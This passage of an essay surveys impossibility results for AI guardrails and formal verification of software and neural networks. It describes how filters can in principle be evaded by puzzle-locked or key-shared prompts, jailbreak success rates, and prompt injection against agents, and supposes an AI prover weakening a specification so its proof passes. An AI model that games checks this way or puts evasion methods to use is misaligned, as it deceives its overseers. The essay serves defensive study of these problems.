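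According to Glukhov and colleagues, a developer could restrict a model to a list of approved inputs or outputs, but this would make the model considerably less useful. With other filters, users could still combine several harmless answers into a harmful whole. They conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

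### Filters with less computing power than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to derive limits on prompt filters in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They require a filter to accept ordinary prompts with high probability, which rules out a filter that rejects everything.

The main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that a sender can lock quickly but that nobody can open without a set amount of computation. The theorem also assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and can't see the model's internal workings. Under these assumptions, some models have harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones, because the request is locked in a puzzle that the model has time to open but the filter doesn't.

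A filter could also solve the puzzle if it ran for as long as the model. Ball and colleagues reply that anyone with such a powerful filter could use it in place of the model, and would then have to make sure the filter itself was aligned.

Ball and colleagues prove stronger results for models that cooperate with malicious users. If the model and the user share a secret key, no polynomial-time filter can recognise the harmful prompts. This assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For every model, Ball and colleagues also construct a second model and a standard of harm. The second model's outputs are harmful by that standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's, even if the filter has more time than the model.

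These theorems show that some models defeat every filter of a given kind. Ball and colleagues concede that their models may behave in contrived ways, but they point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, and cite a 2016 case in which attackers stole over $60 million from Ethereum contracts. They conclude that safety can't come from external filters. That conclusion is too general, since a developer needs a filter for one particular model, and probably didn't train it to solve cryptographic puzzles. The warning is more serious for a company that runs a model from a supplier it doesn't trust.

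*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a wrapper (a defence placed around a model) cannot eliminate all failures if it is continuous and preserves usefulness. Continuity means roughly that small changes to a prompt make only small changes to what the wrapper passes on. An ordinary filter may block one prompt and pass a nearly identical one, so it needn't be continuous.

### Advice that helps both sides

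None of this helps with the historian and the thief who type the same words. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, ask whether an AI that can't tell such users apart could still give advice that helps only the well-meaning ones. They model a defender and an attacker in a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and prove that three conditions can't all hold:

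- In every game, the AI tells the defender enough to compute her best strategy.
- In at least one game, it doesn't tell the attacker enough to compute his.
- Both receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

Suppose a guard can watch only one of two warehouses, and a thief will try to rob one of them, succeeding only if it's unwatched. The left one holds €1 million and the right one €2 million. The guard's best strategy is to watch the right one two-thirds of the time, at random, so that the thief can expect the same gain from either. Once the thief knows this, he can solve simple equations to find his own best strategy, which is to choose the left one two-thirds of the time. In a game this small, he could also find it without knowing the guard's strategy. In large games, Mattsson and colleagues show that finding a best strategy from scratch is probably much harder than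 deriving one side's strategy from the other's.

That "probably" rests on an unproved conjecture about how hard such problems are to solve in parallel. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender, and that the defender has no secret key for reading private advice.

"Harm" here means only that the thief can find his best strategy. If the guard follows her own best strategy, the expected loss is about €667,000 whatever the thief knows. Owners of other warehouses who never asked for advice are the most exposed.

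Public advice can also help only one side. In another of their games, four situations are equally likely. The defender's choice decides the winner in two of them and the attacker's choice decides it in the other two, but neither player knows which situation they are in. If the AI always reveals the situation, each side wins half the time. If it reveals the situation only when the defender's choice decides the winner, she always wins in those two situations and wins half the time in the other two, which is three-quarters of the time overall.

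Mattsson and colleagues chose zero-sum games because helpfulness and harm are easy to define in them, and don't claim that most conversations are zero-sum. The most practical condition to give up is the one about identical advice. Developers can check who their users are, and some already limit new models to approved organisations at first. An attacker can pose as a defender, but will do so only if the advice is worth the trouble.

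### What patching achieves

Vassilev's own advice also depends on the resources an attack requires, because the goal is to make new attacks require more than attackers have. As NIST summarises the advice, testers should constantly look for new jailbreaks, developers should update the guardrails against each one, and organisations should limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

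Updating guardrails is good advice, but the theorem doesn't support it. The theorem applies equally before and after an update, so it can't show that updating makes anyone safer. Vassilev argues that his proof doesn't give attackers a method for defeating guardrails, and that prompts which defeated the old rules may fail against the new ones. Whether updating is enough depends on how quickly attackers find new prompts that work.

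Fast patching can discourage attacks, even if there is always another jailbreak to find, by making the search unprofitable. Suppose a jailbreak costs $100,000 to find and is worth $1,000 to each person who uses it. If 500 people can use it before the developer blocks it, it is worth $500,000 in total, and somebody can profit by finding and selling it. If the developer blocks it after 50 people have used it, it is worth only $50,000, which is less than it cost to find. Fast patching doesn't discourage an attacker who isn't after money, and, like antivirus updates, it comes too late if the first attack is catastrophic.

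Classifiers trained to block harmful prompts and outputs have made jailbreaking harder. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the AI company Anthropic reported that its classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The protected model refused 0.38 percentage points more of its ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computation. Soon afterwards, four participants in a public challenge got past all eight of its levels. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a newer version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and that testers had spent 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, which works for many different questions.

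Neither kind of figure measures the resources a determined attacker would need. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, 50 attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures, but a developer can suspend an account after the first few attempts. The company that ran the tests also reported the results.

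Help Net Security also supports its account by reporting that attacks bypassed Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and GPT-4o in 57%. These attacks involved fine-tuning the models (training them further), so the percentages don't measure how well guardrails resist prompts.

The theorems about usefulness also do not show that current defences have reached a limit. *ShallowDefend* (2026) compares methods of training a model to resist attacks that unfold over a conversation. On one small open model, Qwen3-8B, one of the paper's own variants was safer and more helpful than four retuned rival methods.

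### Limiting what an output can trigger

An AI agent that reads emails and web pages may also encounter instructions that someone has planted in them. A classifier can look for such instructions, but a designer can also limit what happens if the model obeys them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers from Google and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, a system that takes the second approach. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, had also worked on the censorship paper with Glukhov.

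CaMeL uses two models. One receives the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes a short program to carry out the request. The other extracts information from the untrusted data but can't use any tools. An ordinary software interpreter runs that program, tracks where each piece of information came from and checks a policy before each action.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send a contract to the client whose address is in the meeting notes. The first model writes a two-step program that finds the address and sends the contract to it. Nothing in the notes can add a third step that deletes the user's files, but the notes could still supply a false address. The interpreter records that the address came from the notes, so a policy can require the user's approval before the contract goes to anyone who doesn't already have access to it.

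On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with this guarantee, and an undefended system completed 84%. No one could have predicted this loss of usefulness, seven percentage points on these tasks, from the impossibility theorems.

As with Cedar, somebody has to write the policies, and the guarantee covers only what those policies specify. If the notes contain a lie, CaMeL may include it in a summary. It also doesn't protect against harmful requests from users, because it treats those requests as trusted. If it asks for approval too often, people may start to approve without reading.

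## Airliner software and the seL4 kernel: proofs about particular programs

CaMeL's guarantee holds only if its interpreter and the underlying operating system work as intended. Both are conventional software, which engineers have two established ways of proving things about. They can build an automatic analyser that is sound but raises some false alarms, or write a proof for one particular program. Rice's theorem allows both methods, because neither has to give a correct answer for every program.

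### Following a variable through a loop

Many automatic analysers use abstract interpretation, a method that Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s. The analyser works through the code with a simplified description of all the values each variable could have, instead of running the program on particular inputs. One of the simplest descriptions is an interval, which has a lowest and a highest possible value.

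Suppose a controller adds up a sensor's readings in a variable x, which occupies one byte and so can't exceed 255:

```
x = 0
loop forever:
    read s, a whole number from 0 to 10
    if x < 200:  x = x + s
    otherwise:   x = 0
```

Testing can't show that x never overflows, because the loop never ends and the sensor can produce any sequence of readings. The analyser starts with x at 0 and works out that x lies between 0 and 10 after one pass, and between 0 and 20 after two. If it carried on like this, the interval would stop growing after 21 passes. But with a limit of two billion in place of 200, this would take far too long. After a few passes the analyser therefore guesses a much larger upper bound, here 255, and checks whether the guess holds:

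| | x before the pass | x after the pass |
|---|---|---|
| First pass | 0 | 0 to 10 |
| Second pass | 0 to 10 | 0 to 20 |
| Guess | 0 to 255 | 0 to 209 |

If x is below 200, it is at most 199, so adding s gives at most 209. If x is 200 or more, it goes back to 0. Any pass that starts with x between 0 and 255 therefore ends with x between 0 and 209, so x can't overflow however long the loop runs. A property that every pass preserves, such as "x is between 0 and 255", is called an invariant. Invariants let us prove that a program will never do something, without having to follow it forever.

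Guessing large bounds (the technical term is widening) also ensures that the analysis finishes. The disadvantage is that the analyser loses information, which can lead to false alarms. Take these three lines, where a is between 0 and 10:

```
b = a
c = a − b
d = 100 / (c + 5)
```

Since c is always 0, the division is safe. But an analyser that tracks only the intervals of a and b computes that c lies between −10 and 10, so it warns that c + 5 could be 0. A specialist can remove this false alarm by making the analyser record that b is a copy of a. By Rice's theorem, though, no sound analyser that always finishes can avoid false alarms on every program.

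### Astrée and the Airbus flight controls

In 2001 the Cousots and their colleagues at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began to build Astrée, an analyser that tries to prove that C programs have no run-time errors. These errors include dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array and computing a number too large for its variable. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007; first presented in 2003) points out that nobody has to write a specification for such errors, because the conditions to check follow from the code and the rules of C.

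The analyser's designers built it for control programs that read their sensors, compute outputs, wait for the next clock tick and start again. These programs don't request extra memory while running, and their functions don't call themselves. The designers began with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that every alarm was false. They then traced the alarms to their causes and gave the analyser better ways to describe variables. On their main test program, of 132,000 lines, this reduced the number of false alarms from 1,200 to 11, and to three on some versions of the program.

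In November 2003, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors. The program had 132,000 lines, and the analysis took an hour and 20 minutes and raised no false alarms. Airbus also used Astrée on the flight-control software of the A380 before that aircraft's first flight in 2005. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, in *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* (2005), give results for control programs of three sizes:

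| Lines of C | Running time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 46 minutes | 0 |
| 226,000 | 3 hours 57 minutes | 0 |
| 400,000 | 11 hours 48 minutes | 0 |

These results depended on knowledge of what the programs do. Control software is full of digital filters, which smooth a signal by combining each new reading with earlier outputs. If we plot two successive outputs of a filter as a point, each step slightly rotates and shrinks the region where the point can be. Bounding each output by an interval gives a rectangle, but a corner of the rotated rectangle always sticks out of the original, so the rectangle isn't an invariant. An ellipse of the right shape still contains the region after each step, so the designers added ellipses to Astrée.

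The École Normale Supérieure estimates that without such adaptation, analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Blanchet and colleagues calculate that even at a 5% rate, examining the alarms for a program of a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years.

Astrée doesn't need exact answers to avoid false alarms. In one example, a program's output follows a signal that ranges from −128 to 128, and the output never leaves that range either. Astrée proves only that the output stays between −261 and 261, which is enough to rule out an overflow.

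The proofs also rely on a file in which engineers state the range of each sensor and how long the system may run. In another example, rounding errors could build up without limit if the program ran forever. The file limits the run to 3.6 million clock ticks, and Astrée proves that the affected variable stays between −31 and 31 during that time. The proof covers only a limited number of steps, which is reasonable because no aircraft flies forever. However, it no longer applies if a broken sensor delivers a value outside its stated range. A program could also pass the analysis and still move the rudder the wrong way, because that isn't a run-time error.

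### Terminator and the halting problem

A few years later, *Termination Proofs for Systems Code* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2006) described Terminator, a tool for the halting problem itself. It tries to prove that the routines in Windows drivers, the programs that control devices such as keyboards, always finish. If Windows calls a routine that never finishes, the device and perhaps the whole computer may stop responding.

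The traditional way to prove that a loop ends is to find a quantity that falls with every pass but can't fall forever. Finding one can be hard, even for a short loop like this one, in which x and y are whole numbers:

```
while x > 0 and y > 0, do one of these:
    lower x by 1 and let the user choose a new y
    lower y by 1
```

Here x doesn't fall on every pass, and y may rise, so Terminator uses both. Over any stretch of one or more passes, either x or y ends lower than it started. If the loop takes the first option during the stretch, x ends lower, because nothing raises it. Otherwise only y has changed, and it has fallen. Ramsey's theorem, a result from combinatorics, then implies that the loop must end.

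Checking single passes isn't enough. Suppose one option lowered x by 1 and raised y by 1, while the other did the reverse. Every pass would lower x or y, but a loop that started with both at 5 and alternated between the options would run forever. Terminator therefore has to consider stretches of every length, which takes up nearly all its running time.

Terminator builds its argument by trial and error. It looks for a path around the loop that the argument doesn't yet cover, finds a quantity that falls along that path, adds it to the argument and searches again. If it finds no such quantity, it reports the path as a possible endless loop.

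Cook and colleagues ran Terminator on 23 Windows drivers of up to 35,000 lines each. It found eight bugs that Windows developers confirmed, and also made 65 false reports. It reported nothing for seven drivers, which means it proved that all their tested routines finish. The analysis took between five seconds and 44 hours per driver. In one of the confirmed bugs, a driver repeatedly requests characters from another driver until it has enough. If the other driver returns success but delivers nothing, the count never rises, so the loop never ends.

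Terminator gave eight false reports for each bug, but Cook and colleagues write that a driver's developer could easily recognise most of them. Most came from loops that step through a linked list (a chain of items in memory), because Terminator couldn't analyse the length of the chain well. In *Proof Pearl*, Hurd gives a machine-checked proof that if Terminator's method of analysis succeeds, the program does terminate.

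None of this contradicts Turing. For some programs that terminate, Terminator will make a false report or run forever. When its designers later wrote that "proving termination is not always impossible", a column in Communications of the ACM pointed out that they weren't claiming to have solved the halting problem.

### A proof for the seL4 kernel

Heiser (2021) tells his students in *Verification and seL4* that abstract interpretation proves specific properties and can't generally prove that code is correct. He helped design seL4, an operating-system kernel for which a group in Sydney wrote a much more complete proof.

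A kernel has unrestricted access to the machine, so any bug in it could do arbitrary damage. seL4 reduces this risk by being a microkernel, which contains only the functions that need such access. Drivers and most other services run outside it as ordinary programs. A program on seL4 can use memory or a device only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token.

The group wrote an abstract specification describing what every kernel call does but not how. It then proved that the C code refines this specification, meaning that the specification allows everything the code can do. For example, if a specification lets the kernel run any program that is ready, code that always picks the program at the front of a queue refines it. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* dates the proof's completion to 2009.

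People wrote the proof with Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step mechanically. Like the analysis of the byte-sized variable, the proof relies on invariants, because a kernel has no fixed running time. One kind of invariant is that the links in a list always point to the right neighbours. Every kernel operation, including those unrelated to the list, has to preserve every invariant. The proof went through an intermediate, more detailed specification, and invariants took up 80% of the effort of linking the two specifications.

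The group also designed the kernel to make the proof easier. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) explain in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that the verified version runs on a single processor and mostly ignores interruptions while it works. Most calls check all their conditions before changing anything, so the kernel never has to undo a half-finished operation.

According to Trustworthy Systems, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and a proof of 200,000 lines covered 7,500 of them. By 2014, when the group had added further theorems, the proofs and specifications came to 480,000 lines. Klein and colleagues report how much work each part took:

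| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Tools and general-purpose libraries for the proof | 9 |
| Specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the C code refines the abstract specification | 11 |
| Proofs of integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Proof about the compiled program | 2 |

The seL4 developers estimate that building and verifying a new kernel with the same methods would take eight person-years, six of them for the proof. The proof must also be updated when the code changes. One small optimisation took a day to write and another two or three days to verify.

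Student projects and work on a version for Intel processors had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification revealed another 144, most of them simple mistakes. For example, the chip that manages interrupts on ARM processors returns 0xFF when there is no interrupt. Most of the code handled this correctly, but one line tested for zero instead.

### Integrity, confidentiality and the compiled program

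The 2009 proof shows that the code matches the specification, but not that the specification keeps users safe from one another. Klein and colleagues therefore added proofs of integrity (a program can't change data without permission) and confidentiality (it can't obtain data without permission). They also proved that programs can't acquire or pass on rights without authorisation. Harrison and colleagues had shown that such questions are undecidable for access-control systems in general, but seL4 is a single system with fixed rules.

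The integrity proof took only about seven person-months, because a proof about the short abstract specification carries over to the C code. Confidentiality doesn't carry over so easily. Suppose a specification allows a call to return any digit from 0 to 9, and the code always returns the last digit of another user's PIN. The code refines the specification, but it leaks a secret. Klein and colleagues had to spend 18.5 person-months removing such freedom of choice from the abstract specification before they could complete the confidentiality proof. In the process they found ways for information to flow between programs that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. Anyone who relies on the confidentiality theorem has to configure the system to close these channels.

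All these theorems were about C code, but a processor runs the binary, the machine code a compiler produces from the C code. Another proof, which relies partly on SMT solvers of the kind Amazon uses, shows that seL4's binary does what the C code says. The result therefore holds even if the compiler has bugs.

### What the proofs leave out

Klein and colleagues still assume the correctness of the hardware, the start-up code, the hand-written assembly code and the management of caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. They add that no proof can fully show that they built the right system, because "the mental concept of 'the right system' is not a formal one".

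The confidentiality theorem covers the data that programs can read, but not how long their operations take, which can also reveal secrets. Suppose program A reads a certain part of memory only if a secret bit is 1. Program B fills the cache with its own data, waits for A to run, and then measures how long it takes to read that data again. If some reads are slow, A has probably pushed some of B's data out of the cache, which suggests that the bit is 1. B gets this information using only memory it is allowed to read. In 2018 researchers published the Spectre attacks, which use similar timing differences to extract secrets from most modern processors. The seL4 group had also proved an upper limit on how long each call to the kernel takes, but this doesn't prevent such leaks, because calls can take different times within the limit.

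Attackers have tested seL4 in a real vehicle. In 2012 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Its engineers put seL4 on the mission computer of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, and isolated the camera's software from the rest. In 2015 a red team, a group of hackers working for the programme, got access to the camera's part of the system and had six weeks to break into the rest. They could crash the camera's software but could not disrupt the helicopter's flight.

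A well-funded enemy could spend much longer than six weeks on an attack, and most of the helicopter's software had no proof of correctness. But the trial tested things that a proof about the kernel does not cover, such as whether the engineers had configured the isolation properly.

### A verified compiler under random testing

The compiler CompCert offers a more systematic comparison of verified and unverified code. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues in France used Coq to prove that if a C program has a well-defined meaning, the machine code CompCert produces from it behaves as that meaning prescribes. The proof covers every program that CompCert accepts, whereas the binary proof for seL4 covers the compilation of one program. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because a compiler can preserve what a program computes without having to decide what that is.

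In 2011 Xuejun Yang and his colleagues at the University of Utah published a study of bugs in C compilers. They compiled each of many randomly generated programs with several compilers and compared the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

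The wrong-code bugs in CompCert were in parts the proof didn't cover, mainly the front end, which reads the C program and translates it into an internal form. After the developers fixed them, Yang and colleagues tested the newer version for about six years of processor time and found no more wrong-code bugs. They had found bugs in the middle section, which optimises the program, in all the other compilers, but they found none in CompCert's verified middle section.

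They also found a mistake in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but CompCert could produce an instruction that doesn't exist on the real one. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the invalid instruction.

### Proofs written by AI

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) says verified software is rare because writing proofs by hand takes so much work. AI models can now write many of these proofs. In the paper's method, a general-purpose coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, receives a whole lemma and writes the proof without a prescribed procedure. According to the paper, this works better than using systems built specially for proving theorems.

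An AI's mistakes matter less when it writes proofs than in most of its other work, because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) describes LemmaNet, a system that proves conditions extracted from C programs. Its users have to trust the proof checker and the tool that extracts the conditions, but not the language model.

AI models' success at writing programs with proofs varies widely between programming languages. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested that year's models on writing programs together with proofs that the programs met given specifications. The models succeeded on 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny, which leaves much of the proving to automatic solvers. The rate was 44.2% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 26.8% in Lean, which usually needs more detailed proofs. In the Lean tests, the models saw the state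 of an unfinished proof only five times per task.

*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, from October 2026, reports much higher rates in Lean. Its system, CoCo-Prover, had the best results on all five benchmarks in the study, solved every problem in two of them, and cost up to 30.9% less than its strongest competitor. The two papers used different tasks, so the difference between their results doesn't measure a year's progress.

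LemmaNet cost an average of about $0.48 per condition on one benchmark and $1.20 on another. The medians were much lower, so a few difficult conditions accounted for much of the cost. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving all the goals in seL4 would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million. It counts between 70,000 and 140,000 separate goals, depending on whether earlier versions are included, and assumes $12.60 for each, the average reported for another AI prover on its benchmarks.

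That isn't obviously cheaper than the original. Klein and colleagues put the cost of 22.7 person-years at $362 per line of code. For 8,700 lines, that is roughly $140,000 per person-year, so the 11 person-years for the main proof cost about $1.5 million. At LemmaNet's $1.20 per goal, the AI's work would cost only $84,000 to $168,000, but there is no reason to think the goals are equally hard.

All these estimates assume that the AI can prove every goal, which may not be true. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example from seL4 that human experts proved in three steps but language models failed to prove, even after several rounds of error messages from the proof assistant. Proofs about seL4 depend on a large body of the project's own definitions and lemmas (Zhang, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, 2026), which is a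 likely reason the models failed.

### Whether the specification is now the bottleneck

If proofs come to take much less work, people will spend a larger share of their effort on deciding what to prove. The abstract specification of seL4 took about four person-months, compared with 11 person-years for the main proof. If AI cut the work of proving by a factor of a hundred, the proof would take about six person-weeks, less than the specification. The figures for the LemmaNet and seL4 proofs don't show whether this shift has happened yet, because they cover only the work of proving statements that a person or tool had already produced.

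The seL4 team revised its specifications while working on the proof. When people couldn't complete a proof, they had to work out why, and sometimes the specification was wrong. The first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the more detailed one. About half of these changes fixed errors in the design or the algorithms, and the rest made the proof easier.

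An AI could also report such problems. But if it is allowed to edit the specification, it could instead weaken the requirements until it can prove that the program meets them, and the proof checker would accept the proof. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof takes one line. To exclude that program, someone has to notice that the specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

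## Neural networks: from an aircraft collision controller to language models

The proofs about Airbus software and the seL4 kernel relied on structure that programmers had put into the code. A trained neural network has much less of this structure. It consists of layers of simple units connected by numbers called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good enough. People don't choose the individual parameters and usually can't say what any one of them is for.

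Even so, it is decidable whether a particular network can break a precise rule, such as "the output never exceeds 1.5", on inputs within known limits. Many networks consist mainly of units called ReLUs. A ReLU multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the unit is on and outputs the total. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once we know which units are on, the whole network is a linear formula, and standard methods quickly find the largest value of a linear formula over a range of inputs. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ combinations of units that are on, so a computer could settle the question for every input by checking them all. But 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, which is too many to check in practice.

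### Bounding and splitting

Verifiers avoid most of this work by handling many combinations together. A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how. Its inputs, x and y, are the brightness of two pixels, each between 0 and 1:

```
first unit:   x − y if that is positive, otherwise 0
second unit:  y − x if that is positive, otherwise 0
output:       first unit + second unit
```

To check whether the output can exceed 1.5, the verifier first passes intervals through the network, as Astrée does with a program. Since x − y lies between −1 and 1, the first unit outputs a number between 0 and 1. The second unit does too, so the output is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to answer the question, because it allows both units to output 1 at once, although x − y and y − x can't both be positive.

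The verifier then splits on the first unit, which means that it treats "on" and "off" as separate cases:

| | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| First unit on (x > y) | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| First unit off (x ≤ y) | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The output is at most 1 in both cases, so it never exceeds 1.5. If the limit had been 0.9, the verifier could have found a violation, such as x = 1 and y = 0. Each further split can double the number of cases, so the method is fast only if the bounds soon settle most of them.

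### The ACAS Xu networks

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used splitting on networks built for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The system's developers had been storing its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and the size worried them because certified aircraft computers have little memory. As an experiment, they replaced the table with 45 networks that together needed less than three megabytes.

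Each network has 300 ReLUs. It receives five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and gives a score to each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The controller issues the advice with the lowest score. The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height determine which of the 45 networks the controller uses.

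Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can miss a bad input that lies between the tested ones. Katz and colleagues instead wrote down ten rules and searched for inputs that broke them. These are five of the rules:

| Rule | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
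| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If it is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in the time allowed |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

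In the table's first rule, "close" means between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, and "straight ahead" means within about 3.4 degrees. The proof covers every combination of inputs that meets the rule's conditions.

The violation in the last row was a real fault. The network's advice differed from the original table's, simulations had already shown signs of the problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network. But the 35 violations in the third row turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, and the rule had not accounted for this.

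The search took about 110 hours in total to prove one rule for 41 networks, and it produced no answer for four more. It was still far faster than trying every combination. Katz and colleagues often had to split on only about a tenth of the units before the bounds determined all the others.

They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as the satisfiability problem that Spinellis hid in a virus. Take the condition "a or b or c", with 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU is enough to compute

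> 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. A network can do this for every condition in a puzzle and add up the results. Its output can reach the number of conditions only if some values of the variables satisfy them all. (A few extra units keep each input close to 0 or 1.) A method that quickly verified every network would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly, which is probably impossible.

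### The 2026 verification competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from July 2026. The ACAS Xu networks are now one of the easier tests. Three tools solved all 186 problems about them, including the rule on which Reluplex had run out of time, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

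In the main part of the competition, the best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. It proved that the rule held in 1,982 cases and found a violation in 1,182. Here are its results on some of the tests:

| Test | Parameters | Rule | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Collision advice, as above | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Forecasts stay in range, or fall when they should | 45 | 17 | 0 |
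| Electricity grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Planned power flows nearly respect physical limits | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Database and video software | 33,000 to 37 million | Errors stay small, or larger inputs give larger outputs | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes in colour don't change the label | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters. But size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because the rules cover boxes of very different sizes. One test checks whether a network still recognises an object after the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. The 94% also depends on which problems the contributors chose. On one contributor's set of 60 problems, selected to include many hard ones, the best tool solved 38.

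Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though it loses some accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 2 steps, on a scale of 255, in each colour value. It labels 84% of the test images correctly, and a verifier can prove that 66% of the test images would keep their correct label under any such change. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures are 57% and 35%. The worst-case theorem does not cover this trade-off, which depends on the task and the training method.

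One test in the competition uses the same NP-completeness construction to turn 100 random logic puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, into networks. At least two tools solved all 100, with a limit of about 100 seconds per puzzle. Because the puzzles were random, this doesn't show that the hardest ones are easy, but it does show that a worst-case result is a poor guide to how hard a particular problem will be.

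### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, although the result would be 1 if the subtraction came before the addition. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore describe slightly different outputs from those the running network produces.

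Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that an attacker can use this difference. They took a network that a verifier had certified as robust around certain images and found nearby images that the network misclassified when it ran. They also designed networks that misled another verifier.

Katz and colleagues had acknowledged that rounding in Reluplex meant its answers were not guaranteed. A verifier can in principle solve this problem by widening every interval enough to cover the rounding. The makers of PyRAT, a tool in the 2026 competition, say it does this when running on an ordinary processor. The competition's organisers rerun each reported violation with fixed versions of the software, but they admit that a violation very close to the limit may still appear on one computer and not on another.

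Verifiers have ordinary bugs too. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results from one established tool and one from the winner, though some of these may have been violations reported without a valid example. Vibecheck, which came second, had none. Two researchers had built it in two months using Claude Code, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to supply proofs that a small separate program can check, as in proof-carrying code.

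### From sentences in a box to language models

In one of the competition's tests, a language model turns a sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 ReLUs then classifies it, for example as a user's question about whether the chatbot is human. Each sentence is reworded in many ways, and the test uses the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists. The verifier has to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

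The two best tools solved all 1,080 of these problems. The rule held in 418 cases and failed in 662. A failure may be harmless, because the point where the network goes wrong may not correspond to any actual sentence. A proof may not help with a new rewording whose numbers fall outside the box. Each proof also covers only the small network, which has about 4,000 parameters, and takes the language model's numbers as given.

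Verifying the language model itself would be much harder. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the competition's largest network. Language models are transformers, networks in which each word's representation draws on other words through a mechanism called attention. Attention multiplies computed values by one another, so knowing which ReLUs are on no longer reduces the network to a linear formula. The competition included transformers that classify images, but they had at most 76,000 parameters. A rule about a language model's whole answer also involves running the network once for each token.

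### Worst-case results for transformers

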